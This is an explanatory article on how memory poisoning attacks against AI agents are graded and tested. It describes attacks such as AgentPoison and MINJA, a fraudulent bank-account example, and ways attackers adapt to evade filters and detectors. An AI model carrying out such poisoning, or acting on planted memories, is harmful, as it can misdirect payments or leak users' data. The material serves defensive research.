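# Graded adaptive attack suites for testing defences against memory poisoning in AI agents

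## Agent memory, how it is poisoned, and what a graded attack suite is

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that it can read email, browse the web, run code or make payments. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and by itself it keeps none of that text after a session ends. Developers therefore add a long-term memory, a store outside the model where the agent saves notes on its user, its past tasks and facts it has come across. When a new task begins, the agent retrieves the relevant notes.

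Memory poisoning means getting content into this store so that it steers a later answer or action towards an attacker's aim. Researchers test defences against it with graded attack suites, which are fixed sets of attacks ordered by the attacker's access, subtlety or knowledge of the defence. Memory poisoning developed from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. The two differ mostly in how long their effects can last. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, as saying that a prompt injection typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. This delay makes detection harder. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security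 in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that the poisoning is over before the harm begins, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time never covers both at once.

### From a web page to a wrong payment

Suppose an agent keeps the accounts of a small firm. Its user asks it to look up a supplier's delivery terms, and the agent opens a web page that an attacker wrote. The page lists delivery terms and also mentions that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. Nothing on the page reads like an order to the agent. The agent answers the question and saves a note with the new account number. Five weeks later, when the web page may no longer exist, the user forwards an invoice and asks the agent to pay it. The agent searches its memory for the supplier, finds the note and sends the money to the attacker.

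*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an email misstates where the user wants outgoing invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference may leak all the later ones.

The attack has to succeed at three stages, which are writing, retrieval and use. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success separately for each. Writing succeeds if the meaning that matters to the attacker is in the store after the agent has processed the content, even if the agent has summarised or reworded it. Retrieval succeeds if a memory derived from that content comes back for a later query of the expected kind. Use succeeds if the retrieved memory changes the agent's visible behaviour, such as its answer, plan, recommendation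 or choice of tool.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may save something because a piece of text tells it to, or because its developer has given it a standing policy to keep useful information. It may also summarise a long session when the context window fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The bank-account note came in through the standing policy, so the attacker could plant it without a command, by supplying a fact that seemed worth keeping. Dash and colleagues observe that developers often phrase such policies vaguely, which leaves the model to interpret what it should save.

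To retrieve memories, many systems convert the query and the stored memories into embeddings and return the few memories closest to the query. Embeddings are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Other systems also use keywords, recency or links between notes. A poisoned memory must rank above other stored memories to reach the context window, and even then the agent may ignore it as irrelevant or prefer other evidence.

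The stages also interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues ran four published attacks against four open-source memory systems on 100 cases. When they reworded the planted content to match later queries better, the share that survived writing fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. Retrieval succeeded in 93.1% of cases when they placed the original content directly in the store, but in 77.9% when it first went through the agent's memory writer. They use these gaps to motivate their own attack, but the gaps also matter for testing defences, because a test that inserts poison directly into the store skips a stage at which many attacks fail.

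Yang and colleagues traced the whole path in an experiment published in November 2026. They appended one untuned malicious instruction to a tool result in the first session of each of 93 multi-session runs. The agent, which used GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, then continued with ordinary tasks. They counted the instruction as present even if only a paraphrase or fragment of it appeared.

| Memory system | Poison written (share of runs) | Poison retrieved (share of later tasks) | Attacker's aim reached (share of later tasks) |
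|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta (hierarchical memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti (graph of entities and relations) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti have equal results in the last column, but for different reasons. Mem0 lost much of the poison at the writing stage, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti stored the poison in nearly every run but often failed to retrieve it. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the search returned facts that left it out. The last column alone does not show which stage to strengthen.

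Studies also use the same name for measures that cover different stages. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves the aim, but readers can learn little from it unless they know which stage it covers. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the memory store. Yang and colleagues use the term only for success in the session where the agent first encounters the poison, and use other names for what happens later.

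### AgentPoison and MINJA

The early work assumed an attacker who could write to the store. In *AgentPoison* (July 2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on general LLM agents through their memory or knowledge base. The attacker adds a handful of records, each pairing a harmful action with a normal-looking query that contains a short trigger phrase. An optimisation procedure chooses the trigger so that the embeddings of queries containing it cluster tightly, far from those of ordinary queries. Any later query with the trigger then retrieves the poisoned records, while other queries work as before.

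An attacker needs to plant very few records to poison an agent's memory. Chen and colleagues planted 20 in a driving agent's memory of about 23,000 experiences, four in a question-answering agent's base of 10,000 passages, and two among about 700 records of a healthcare agent. The models were GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3. Their abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but the body of the paper gives 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end. The figure in the abstract therefore appears to describe retrieval, although Lin and colleagues repeat it in their survey as attack success. The attack also depends on two strong assumptions, that the attacker can write to the memory store and that the trigger appears in the victim's query.

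Dong, Xu and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (March 2025). Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and appends a plausible reason to look up the second patient instead. The agent follows the reason and stores the question together with its own reasoning. The attacker repeats this, appending less text each time, until the memory holds a normal question followed by corrupted reasoning. When a real user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records as worked examples and imitates them.

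Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, web shopping and multiple-choice questions, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reported an average injection success rate of 98.2% and an average attack success rate of 76.8%. Injection succeeded when the agent produced the planted reasoning for one of the attacker's own queries, and the attack succeeded when it did so for a separate victim query. Attack success ranged from 57.0% for swapped patient identities on GPT-4 to 98.9% for shopping on GPT-4o. The agents' memories began empty or with four harmless records, but Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, later found much lower success when relevant legitimate memories were already present. In other, more recent attacks, the attacker doesn't need to converse with the agent and can publish a page or send a document and wait.

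Deployed products are also exposed. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The vulnerability has been disclosed and fixed. Dash and colleagues list real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

### Three families of defence

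Some defences filter by content, checking the candidate memory or the document behind it and rejecting whatever looks hostile. In May 2026, *MemMorph* tested three such filters against an attack that biases an agent's choice of tools by planting records of past experience. The simplest was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model's probabilities to pick out unnatural text. The others were a small classifier trained to separate adversarial from benign text, and an auditor, a second language model prompted to flag suspicious entries. The auditor did best, cutting the attack success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the tasks. The same researchers built the attack and set up the defences. The filters struggled because the planted records were fluent and read like legitimate ones. The note about the supplier's bank account is hard to filter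 for the same reason, since suppliers do change banks and announce it in roughly those terms.

Consensus-based validation compares a memory with related memories and treats it as suspect if it disagrees with them. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) names A-MemGuard as a system that validates retrieved memories by consensus. If the firm's store held records of six earlier payments to the old account, the new note would stand out, however harmless its phrasing. A genuine change of bank would stand out just as much on the first day, and treating it as suspect would reduce utility, meaning how well the defended agent still does legitimate work, including using legitimate memories. The method also assumes that the agreeing memories come from independent sources, ones that no single party controls and that do not copy one another. Six matching notes from one hostile website would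 not meet that condition.

The remaining family tracks provenance, the record of which channel a memory came from and what it was derived from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records the agent that created the memory, the protocol it arrived by, that agent's trust score at the time, and a dated list of later changes. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assigns trust labels by channel alone. User messages and system configuration rank high, while web content, tool output and notes from other agents rank low. A writer may lower its own label but never raise it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) takes the lower of the channel's trust and the confidence that the text expresses, so an attacker cannot use confident wording to raise a memory's score above its channel's trust.

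A provenance label does not show whether content is true, since a web page can be right and a user wrong. This is why the system can assign labels without judging truth, and also why *Utility Under Attack* holds that a defence built on them cannot be complete. Labels also have to survive the agent's handling of the content. Laundering is a change, such as summarising, that makes content from a weak source look as if it came from a trusted one. *MemLineage* (2026) tests a case where the agent summarises an outside vendor's document in one session and saves the summary under the user's name. In the next session, the agent retrieves only the summary and proposes a tool call. MemLineage's defence traces each memory's ancestry and refuses sensitive actions that depend on untrusted ancestors, without restricting ordinary recall. If the accounting agent's software had recorded the bank-account note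 simply as the agent's own work, the history would have omitted the web page, and this kind of defence would have had no record of the untrusted source.

### Why one fixed attack is a poor test

A defence fitted to one form of an attack can miss other forms. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries from their MINJA attack, using a prompt that described the particular substitution the attack used on the healthcare agent. With this prompt, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one set of patient records and 130 of 135 on another, but none of 135 on the shopping agent and none of 90 on the question-answering agent. A test confined to the healthcare agent would have made the prompt look close to a solution. A general prompt about potential risk caught 53 malicious queries on the shopping agent and 29 on the question-answering agent. It did nearly as well as the fitted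 prompt on the healthcare agent, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the first set of records.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies documents that plant memories for use in a later session, and in May 2026 it reported tests of a defence that hardens the assistant's system prompt. Under the original attack, the assistant wrote the planted memory in 6.2% of cases on Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% on DeepSeek-v4. After the researchers adapted the attack, the rates were 64.6% and 21.8%. These rates cover only the writing of the memory, not its use in a later session, and the same researchers ran both the attack and the defence. Still, the 6.2% rate was a poor guide to how the defence would perform against an adapted attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had already made a similar argument about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

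Testing only with unoptimised attacks can also mislead buyers who are comparing memory systems. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Letta at first ranked in the middle of five systems, with the attacker achieving their aim on 15.3% of later tasks. After an automated optimiser had refined the malicious text for each system, Letta was the worst at 46.3%, while Mem0 and Graphiti, which had been level, were at 21.0% and 9.3%.

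Researchers distinguish static attacks, written without regard to the defence under test, from adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted against that defence. A searching attacker is an adaptive attacker, usually automated, that tries many variants and uses the feedback to improve them. A graded attack suite orders attacks by strength, and each level is called a rung. The results show which rungs a defence withstands and which it does not. On adaptive rungs, the attack text has to change with the defence, so the suite can instead hold the attacker's method, knowledge and budget fixed.

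*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) is an example of a graded suite, with 1,227 cases at three levels. At the first level, the attacker plants a single openly harmful record. At the second, the attacker spreads the content over several records that look harmless individually, and the harm appears when the agent retrieves and combines them. At the third, the planted records have no effect until an ordinary situation, such as a month-end report, triggers them. Each case contains a benign history, the injection, a later query, and two reference outcomes, one clean and one poisoned, so that the tester can run the same query with and without the poison. The researchers generated 12,760 raw cases, sent 2,575 to human reviewers, and froze the set that survived.

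Without a defence, the ten models in the study gave the poisoned outcome in 54.7% (GPT-4o) to 66.9% (GPT-5) of cases, although all of them answered more than 91% of the clean versions correctly. Consistency checks run when records were written to memory substantially reduced the success of attacks on the lowest rung, but did not reliably do so on the two rungs above, because checking one record at a time cannot detect harm that arises only from a combination of records or from later circumstances. If the suite had included only its lowest rung, the checks would have passed. However, the cases are fixed, so even those on the top rung do not adapt to the defence being tested.

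Terms for the rungs, including the descriptive labels "weak-source" and "consensus", vary between papers. Here, a weak source is a channel the defence trusts little, such as a web page, an incoming email or an unverified user. A consensus attack plants several mutually supporting memories so that false content passes for the agreed view. Dash and colleagues, for instance, use "weak-signal" for attacks with no detectable pattern in the wording, regardless of how far the defence trusts the channel. They also describe an attack that repeats a claim across several inputs, verbatim or in paraphrase, so that the agent's summariser treats the repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the claim. This resembles a consensus attack, but it works when the agent writes memories and would succeed even if the agent never compared them.

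## How the rungs are ordered

Each higher rung of a graded attack suite can give the attacker more ways to get content into memory, make the harm less visible in any single memory, or give the attacker more knowledge of the defence. Papers often combine these into one scale of difficulty, which makes their results hard to compare, because an attack near the top of one paper's scale can be at the bottom of another's.

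In the accounting example, a dismissed bookkeeper who still has the database password can write directly into the agent's memory, which is the most access any attacker could have. If he adds a single record that sends every payment to his own account, without knowing that a filter screens the memories, his attack ranks highest for access and lowest on the other two scales. A stranger who only owns a website has much less access, but may have read the filter's published code and spread the false claim over three pages that each look harmless. Changing the password would stop only the bookkeeper.

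### The attacker's access

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) defines three classes of access. With write access, the attacker can put any text into the store. With query access, the attacker can only send ordinary queries that lead the agent to save entries itself. With single-interaction access, the attacker gets one entry, whose content is fixed in advance. AgentPoison belongs to the first class, MINJA to the second and InjecMEM to the third. InjecMEM plants its memory in one exchange, and its broad anchor phrases let it work without knowledge of the agent's retrieval model.

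Each class allows the attacker only some of what the class above it allows. A defence that held against everything an attacker with write access could do would therefore also hold against the other two classes. But a test runs only particular attacks, and AgentPoison is one of many that such an attacker could try. Gowda measured how many poisoned entries several defences caught in a store of 1,000 synthetic memories. Gowda designed one of those defences, MEMSAD, and also implemented the attacks that tested it.

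| Defence | AgentPoison (write access) | MINJA (query access) | InjecMEM (single interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Similarity to 16 fixed probe texts | 100% | 7% | 60% |
| MEMSAD, calibrated on ordinary queries | 0% | 40% | 20% |

MEMSAD flags a new memory if it is unusually close to recent queries, because the agent retrieves a poisoned memory only if it is close to the victim's query. It missed every AgentPoison entry until Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the attack's trigger, and then it caught them all. The probe texts caught every AgentPoison entry from the start but almost none from MINJA. No row in the table rises or falls steadily with access, so a defence's success against the attack with the most access does little to predict its success against attacks with less.

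A watermarking defence caught all three attacks in simulation. It marks legitimate entries as they enter the store and rejects unmarked ones. Gowda warns that the defence fails silently when the agent's automatic saving bypasses the controlled route into the store, and MINJA depends on automatic saving.

Attack success fell as the attacker's access decreased, but detection did not. The agent retrieved a poisoned memory for 100% of victim queries under AgentPoison, 14% under MINJA and 7% under InjecMEM. Once the poison had reached the context window, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action 20% of the time for AgentPoison and never for the other two. The comparison is imperfect because the three attacks planted 5, 10 and 15 entries respectively, although the definition of single-interaction access allows only one. AgentPoison's 100% also applies only when the trigger appears in the victim's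 query, and the figure was 25% with plain queries. To make the trigger appear, an attacker needs some influence over the query as well as the memory store, and a single scale does not capture these two kinds of access.

How much an attacker gains from write access also depends on the memory system. In Gowda's test, Mem0's rewording of new content reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate to zero, while stores that keep the raw text remained fully exposed.

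### How visible the harm is in one memory

Two papers from 2026 share the name MemPoison. The relevant one is the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, MemPoison-Bench, which has three levels. L1 has 353 cases that plant a single openly harmful record, L2 has 253 that spread the harm over several records, and L3 has 621 in which the planted record waits for a trigger. To redirect a supplier's payments at L2, for example, one record might list the supplier's two offices, another might describe one of them as preferable for payments, and a third might give that office's details.

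The levels describe how the harm is arranged in memory, not how well its wording is disguised. At every level, including L1, human reviewers kept a case only if the planted content looked benign and an agent might plausibly save it. L1 records therefore stand out mainly because they contradict something already in memory, and seldom because they sound hostile. The reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidates outright, and most of the rejected cases were L1 cases that were too explicit or unrealistic. This filtering probably makes the lowest rung harder than a random collection of direct attacks.

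Access and knowledge stay the same across the three levels. The attacker can use user messages, tool results or messages from other agents, but cannot touch the database and does not take any defence into account. The benchmark therefore isolates the effect of visibility fairly well. Gao and colleagues ran it on ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama 3.1-8B, GLM4-32B and three sizes of Qwen. They counted an attack as successful when the agent's final answer matched the attacker's target. Without a defence, the average success rate varied much more across the three levels (45.4% to 76.7%) than across the three channels (60.6% to 63.9%).

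The table gives success rates for some of the defences, averaged over the models, along with the share of tasks the agents answered correctly when no poison was present.

| Defence | L1 | L2 | L3 | Correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Novelty filter at writing | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
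| Source-weighted retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The three above combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Prompt Guard (injection classifier) | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

Gao and colleagues built the first three defences and their combination as baselines for their benchmark, and adapted the rest from published work. Half of the cases are L3, so a defence's overall average mostly reflects its performance on that level.

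The consistency check nearly eliminated L1 attacks, and its scoring rule shows why it did less well above that. It compares a new record with each trusted memory and computes

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × conflicting detail + 0.20 × update wording.

Conflicting detail means a mismatch in something like an email address or a web domain, and update wording means terms that announce a replacement. The check rejects the record if the highest risk exceeds 0.58. An L1 record that openly replaces an address scores 0.55 from the conflict and the update wording, so a slight overlap with the old record takes it over the threshold. A fragment from an L2 case may contain neither a conflict nor update wording. It would then score 0.45 and pass even if all its words overlapped with an existing memory. The check can compare later fragments with earlier ones, but it has no access to fragments that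 have not yet arrived or to the query that will bring them together.

The 93.7% in the last column does not measure how many genuine updates the check would reject, because the check admits the initial memories without examining them and the clean runs contain no later updates. The benchmark's separate reject-everything control reveals this gap.

Source-weighted retrieval leaves the store unchanged and multiplies each memory's relevance score by a trust weight of 1.0 for the original context, 0.7 for user messages, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. This hardly affected L1 and L3 but cut L2 by two thirds, probably because the agent retrieved only three memories per query. An L2 attack needs all of its fragments among those three, so demoting one is enough to break it. An L1 or L3 attack needs only one record, which can still be retrieved if it matches the query well.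 The novelty filter, which rejects records with unfamiliar words or addresses, was also far more effective against L2 than against L1, perhaps because it has several chances to catch a fragment.

The protection against L2 may not carry over to agents that retrieve more memories. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of retrieved memories without any defence, L2 success rose sharply once the agent retrieved about two or more. A defence that works by crowding out one fragment would be less effective if the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three.

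The language-model judge, Qwen3-8B, did slightly better on L3 than on L2, which suggests that the two levels hide harm in different ways and do not fall on a single scale. A dormant L3 record contains the whole harmful rule, including the condition that activates it, so a judge can object to it before that condition arises. The judge has less to object to in the pieces of an L2 attack. Most of the other defences did worst on L3, partly because L3 had a higher success rate to begin with. Whether the upper rungs are really harder is a question for later.

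Slightly more L1 attacks got through with the perplexity filter than with no defence. The filter also removed so many legitimate technical notes that correct answers fell to 61.3%. When it removes the note containing the right address, the agent has only the planted address to use.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether harm was distributed as the levels assume. They took cases where the poison had reached the context window, removed it, ran the query again, and measured how far the answer moved away from the attacker's target on a scale from 0 to 1. At L1, removing the one record moved the answer by 0.266. At L2, removing a pair of fragments moved it by 0.478, and the effects of removing each fragment separately added up to 0.176 more than that. This excess would have been zero if the fragments had contributed independently, and 0.478 if each had been indispensable, because removing either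 one would then have done as much as removing both. The fragments therefore depended partly on one another. At L3, removing the record moved the answer by 0.414 when the trigger was present, which was 0.242 more than without it. The supposedly dormant records therefore still had an effect of about 0.17 when the trigger was absent.

The stage at which attacks failed also differed by level. Averaged over the write-time defences, models and memory designs, 40.2% of L1 cases were blocked at the write stage, while 25.8% got through and influenced the answer. The most distinctive failure at L2 came later, at retrieval. In 38.6% of cases, the store admitted the fragments but the agent failed to retrieve them all together. When it did, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. At L3, 47.2% of cases passed every stage and influenced the answer.

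#### Signal strength and plausibility

Dash and colleagues also grade attacks by visibility, but they judge it from the incoming text, whereas MemPoison-Bench uses the stored record. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases in six classes and 2,997 benign examples. The attack cases cover seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and file operations. A class is strong-signal if a classifier could recognise a pattern in the raw payload, and weak-signal otherwise. The strong-signal classes are direct commands to remember something, commands that take effect when the user gives a common reply, and claims repeated so that a summariser will keep them. The weak-signal classes are invented facts that fit the agent's saving policy, invented records of past successes, and task interactions that the agent turns into a harmful procedure.

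MPBench does not vary trust in the source. Every payload reaches the agent through a weak source, such as a web page, document, email, file or tool result. A strong-signal command and a weak-signal fact on the same web page would get the same provenance label. The attacker's access and knowledge are also fixed. The attacker cannot pose as the user or see the memory, and knows only what is in the agent's public documentation.

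Each case runs over two sessions. In the first, the agent carries out a task that exposes it to the payload, and a separate language model then checks whether the planted instruction reached the memory. In the second, the agent gets a related query, and the testers check whether its response follows the instruction. They report how often it does so only for cases where the instruction reached the memory. In some task types, including email and web browsing, the agent receives the payload as a labelled block of external data instead of fetching it with a tool, which is simpler than the route a real attack would take.

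The tests, published in 2026, used GPT-OSS-120B in two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks reached memory in 18% to 68% of cases and weak-signal attacks in 8% or 32%, depending on the class. On Hermes, which saves much more freely, the figures were 43% to 85% for strong-signal attacks and 58% to 73% for weak-signal attacks. The weak-signal attacks are harder to detect, but they reached memory less often on the more cautious OpenClaw, because content that merely looks worth saving is less certain to be saved than content with an explicit command.

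Detection moved the other way and was lower for weak-signal attacks. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a 70-billion-parameter model to find injected instructions, detected 84.4% of strong-signal attacks and 42.5% of weak-signal ones. A smaller classifier, PIGuard, detected 51.7% and 18.3%. After Dash and colleagues retrained PIGuard on memory poisoning data, it detected 48.3% and 46.7%. Retraining nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of attack, but PIGuard still missed more than half of each and detected fewer strong-signal attacks than PromptArmor.

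A third way to grade visibility is by how believable the content is. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on six planted attacks ordered by plausibility. Spencer describes the attacks as non-adaptive. A graph that stored other people's statements as claims, with their sources, withstood all six. Stores that turned such statements into plain facts failed on mundane attacks. Spencer also released an open-source memory library that preserves provenance in a similar way to the graph.

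The graph's perfect result across the six rungs is less impressive than it looks, because the rungs are ordered by how plausible the claim is, which barely affects this defence. The graph protects memory by recording who made each claim, and this works the same way whether the claim is likely or unlikely. Higher rungs test a defence harder only if they increase something the defence relies on. For the graph, that would mean attacks that change or erase the record of who made a claim.

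### How much the attacker knows about the defence

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of attacker knowledge, numbered 0 to 3 and unrelated to L1 to L3 above. TRIS protects retrieval systems, where a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. The attacker adds false documents to the collection. No agent decides what to save, so the writing stage is missing, but the levels would apply equally well to a memory defence.

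TRIS filters the retrieved documents in three layers. The first converts them into embeddings with a different model from the one used for retrieval, sorts them into groups and keeps the largest group. The second discards any document whose opening words overlap too much with the question, because attackers often copy the question so that the system retrieves their document. The third asks a language model to answer the question without any documents and discards documents that strongly contradict its answer.

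| Level | What the attacker knows | What this makes possible | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defence | Using existing attacks unchanged | Yes |
| 1 | Which checks the defence runs, but not their settings | Rewording the copied question and writing the false claim in an encyclopedic style | Yes |
| 2 | Also the embedding model in the first layer | Optimising a document to land in the largest group | No |
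| 3 | Also the second layer's thresholds and the model's unaided answer | Writing a false claim that the model finds as plausible as its own answer | No |

Bin Munir and colleagues developed both the defence and the adapted attacks. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer contained the attacker's false claim. At Level 0, the first two layers limited the success rate to 3%. At Level 1, the attacker reworded the copied question, and the success rate rose to 32%. The rewording barely affected retrieval. On average, 4.97 of the 5 planted documents still appeared among the 50 that the system retrieved, compared with all 5 before. The second layer now discarded about one document per hundred questions. Turning on the third layer reduced the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from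 43% to 61%, but added about 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The 15% comes from one kind of rewording, so it does not bound what a Level 1 attacker could achieve. In a smaller, 30-question test, the researchers forced the planted documents to the top of the context. Reworded attacks then succeeded 57% of the time against two layers, and 33% to 40% of the time with the third layer on.

"White-box" is ambiguous here because it can refer to knowledge of different parts of the system. One Level 0 attack is white-box because the attacker optimises the text using the retrieval model's internals, but the attacker knows nothing about TRIS. This attack succeeded 53% of the time against the first two layers, compared with 32% for the Level 1 attack. The comparison is rough because the Level 0 attack also had a higher success rate without defences, at about 74% against 45%. Still, detailed knowledge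 of the retriever can do more damage than general knowledge of the defence, so a suite should state which of the two it gives the attacker.

Levels 2 and 3 have been described but not tested. Bin Munir and colleagues argue that these attacks would be difficult because one document would have to satisfy three unrelated constraints. They call the lack of tests an important limitation, and concede that the first layer becomes a single point of failure once the attacker knows its model. Another of their experiments weakens the argument that Level 2 is hard, which rests partly on the two embedding models arranging texts differently. When they replaced the second model with the retriever's own, attack success on Natural Questions was 33% instead of 32%, so the difference between the models had no measurable effect on the attacks they ran. It might matter more against an attacker who optimises for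 both models, but nobody has tried this against TRIS.

### Raising knowledge without raising access

Gowda did run a test in which only the attacker's knowledge changed. In each of the three access classes, the attacker now knew MEMSAD's calibration values and threshold, and replaced words with synonyms until the detection score fell. Gowda's proof that evading the detector lowers a memory's retrieval rank applies only to continuous changes to an embedding, so it does not cover word substitutions. With an average of four to five substitutions per entry, the attacker evaded detection for 80% of MINJA's entries and all of AgentPoison's and InjecMEM's, without any loss in retrieval. The InjecMEM attacker in this test ranks lowest for access and highest for knowledge, and it reduced MEMSAD's detection rate on InjecMEM entries from 20% to zero.

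MemPoison-Bench has no such variant. The consistency check's 4.8% at L1 was measured against an attacker who had never seen its scoring rule. An attacker who knew the rule could reword an L1 record to score lower. The attack would still be on the lowest rung, because it would still be a single, directly harmful record, but the 4.8% figure would no longer apply to it.

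## Attacks through weak sources

On the weak-source rung, the attacker can write only through channels that the defence already rates as low-trust, and the defence records the channel correctly. In the accounting example, the false bank account comes from a web page, and the memory's record lists a web page as the source. Attacks that change this label belong to a higher rung, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) assumes from the start that the attacker can make such changes.

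The source label is correct in these attacks, so they test how the defence uses it. The attacker can still repeat a claim many times or word it persuasively. If trust depends on past behaviour, the attacker can also behave well for a while first. A fair test also includes true content from the same channels, since otherwise a defence could pass by ignoring them.

### From a source to a trust score

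Some defences give each kind of source a fixed score. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) gives an unverified outside sender 0. A verified outsider, such as a partner company that signs its messages, gets 0.5, and so does an internal request without a verified user. An authenticated employee gets 1.

MemSentry examines each proposed memory before saving it, and then accepts it, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it. It quarantines everything from a source with a score of 0, whatever the content. For other sources, it quarantines a memory if the following sum reaches 0.70:

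risk = 0.25 × (1 − trust) + 0.30 × semantic risk + 0.20 × access risk + 0.15 × projected damage + 0.10 × reach

A classifier estimates the semantic risk from the text. Access risk measures how far the memory affects components that the sender has no permission to use, and reach is the share of all components affected. The formula for projected damage multiplies by distrust of the sender, so projected damage is zero for an authenticated employee. The employee's total therefore cannot exceed 0.60, and MemSentry sends suspicious memories from employees to review but never quarantines them automatically.

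Roy and Basu tested their own system on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4, with four different classifiers. All four versions quarantined every attack from outside. The fixed rule for unverified outsiders guarantees this result, so it doesn't measure how well the system recognises poison. When the rule did not settle the case, the classifiers did much worse. On ten pairs of similarly worded messages with different security implications, the best classifier got both messages right in only three pairs. The tests also covered only single writes, with no repetition or slow build-up of trust.

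MemSentry would have kept the web page's bank-account note out of the accounting agent's memory. It would also have quarantined a genuine notice from the supplier if it came from an unverified address.

*SuperLocalMemory* scores the agent that writes the memory, and the score changes with that agent's behaviour. A new agent starts at 1.0. Each observed signal then changes its trust by

signal size / (1 + 0.01 × number of earlier signals).

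Good signals, such as consistent writes, add 0.01 to 0.02, while bad signals, such as contradictory writes or a sudden burst of activity, subtract 0.02 to 0.03. The system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once its trust falls below 0.3. The divisor makes trust more stable as the history grows, which matters for the patient attacker discussed below.

### Repeating the claim

A false claim that fails once may succeed after fifty repetitions, so volume is the first thing to test. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, published in July 2026, reports a simulation of this kind of attack. The simulated memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities with every new observation. Four trusted observations first establish the true value. The attacker then sends between 1 and 50 false observations through a channel with a trust score of 0.2.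 An attack succeeds if the false value displaces the true one. Each figure in the table comes from 400 trials.

| How the memory settles conflicts | 1 false observation | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates beliefs, with trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates beliefs, with trust capped by the channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

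The cap limits each observation's reliability to its channel's trust. Without the difference in trust between sources, the attack again succeeded every time. The cap protected the memory at any volume when the channel's trust was 0.5 or less, but failed above about 0.55.

The threshold follows from how the evidence adds up. For a fact with two possible values, the log-odds of one value is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other. A 95% belief in the true value therefore has log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. An observation with reliability r moves the log-odds by ln(r/(1 − r)) towards the observed value. At a reliability of 0.55 this is about 0.20, so 14 false observations leave the true value more likely, and 15 make the false value more likely. At a reliability of 0.5 the shift is zero, so no number of observations changes the belief.

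This example uses the paper's update rule, but the 95% starting belief is illustrative, since the simulation started from four trusted observations. A similar calculation may explain why failures appeared at about 0.55 instead of just above 0.5. If the four trusted observations each had a reliability of 0.9, the attacker would need 44 false ones at a trust of 0.55, but 110 at 0.52. With floods of at most 50 false observations, a channel trusted at 0.52 would look safe, although a large enough flood would succeed.

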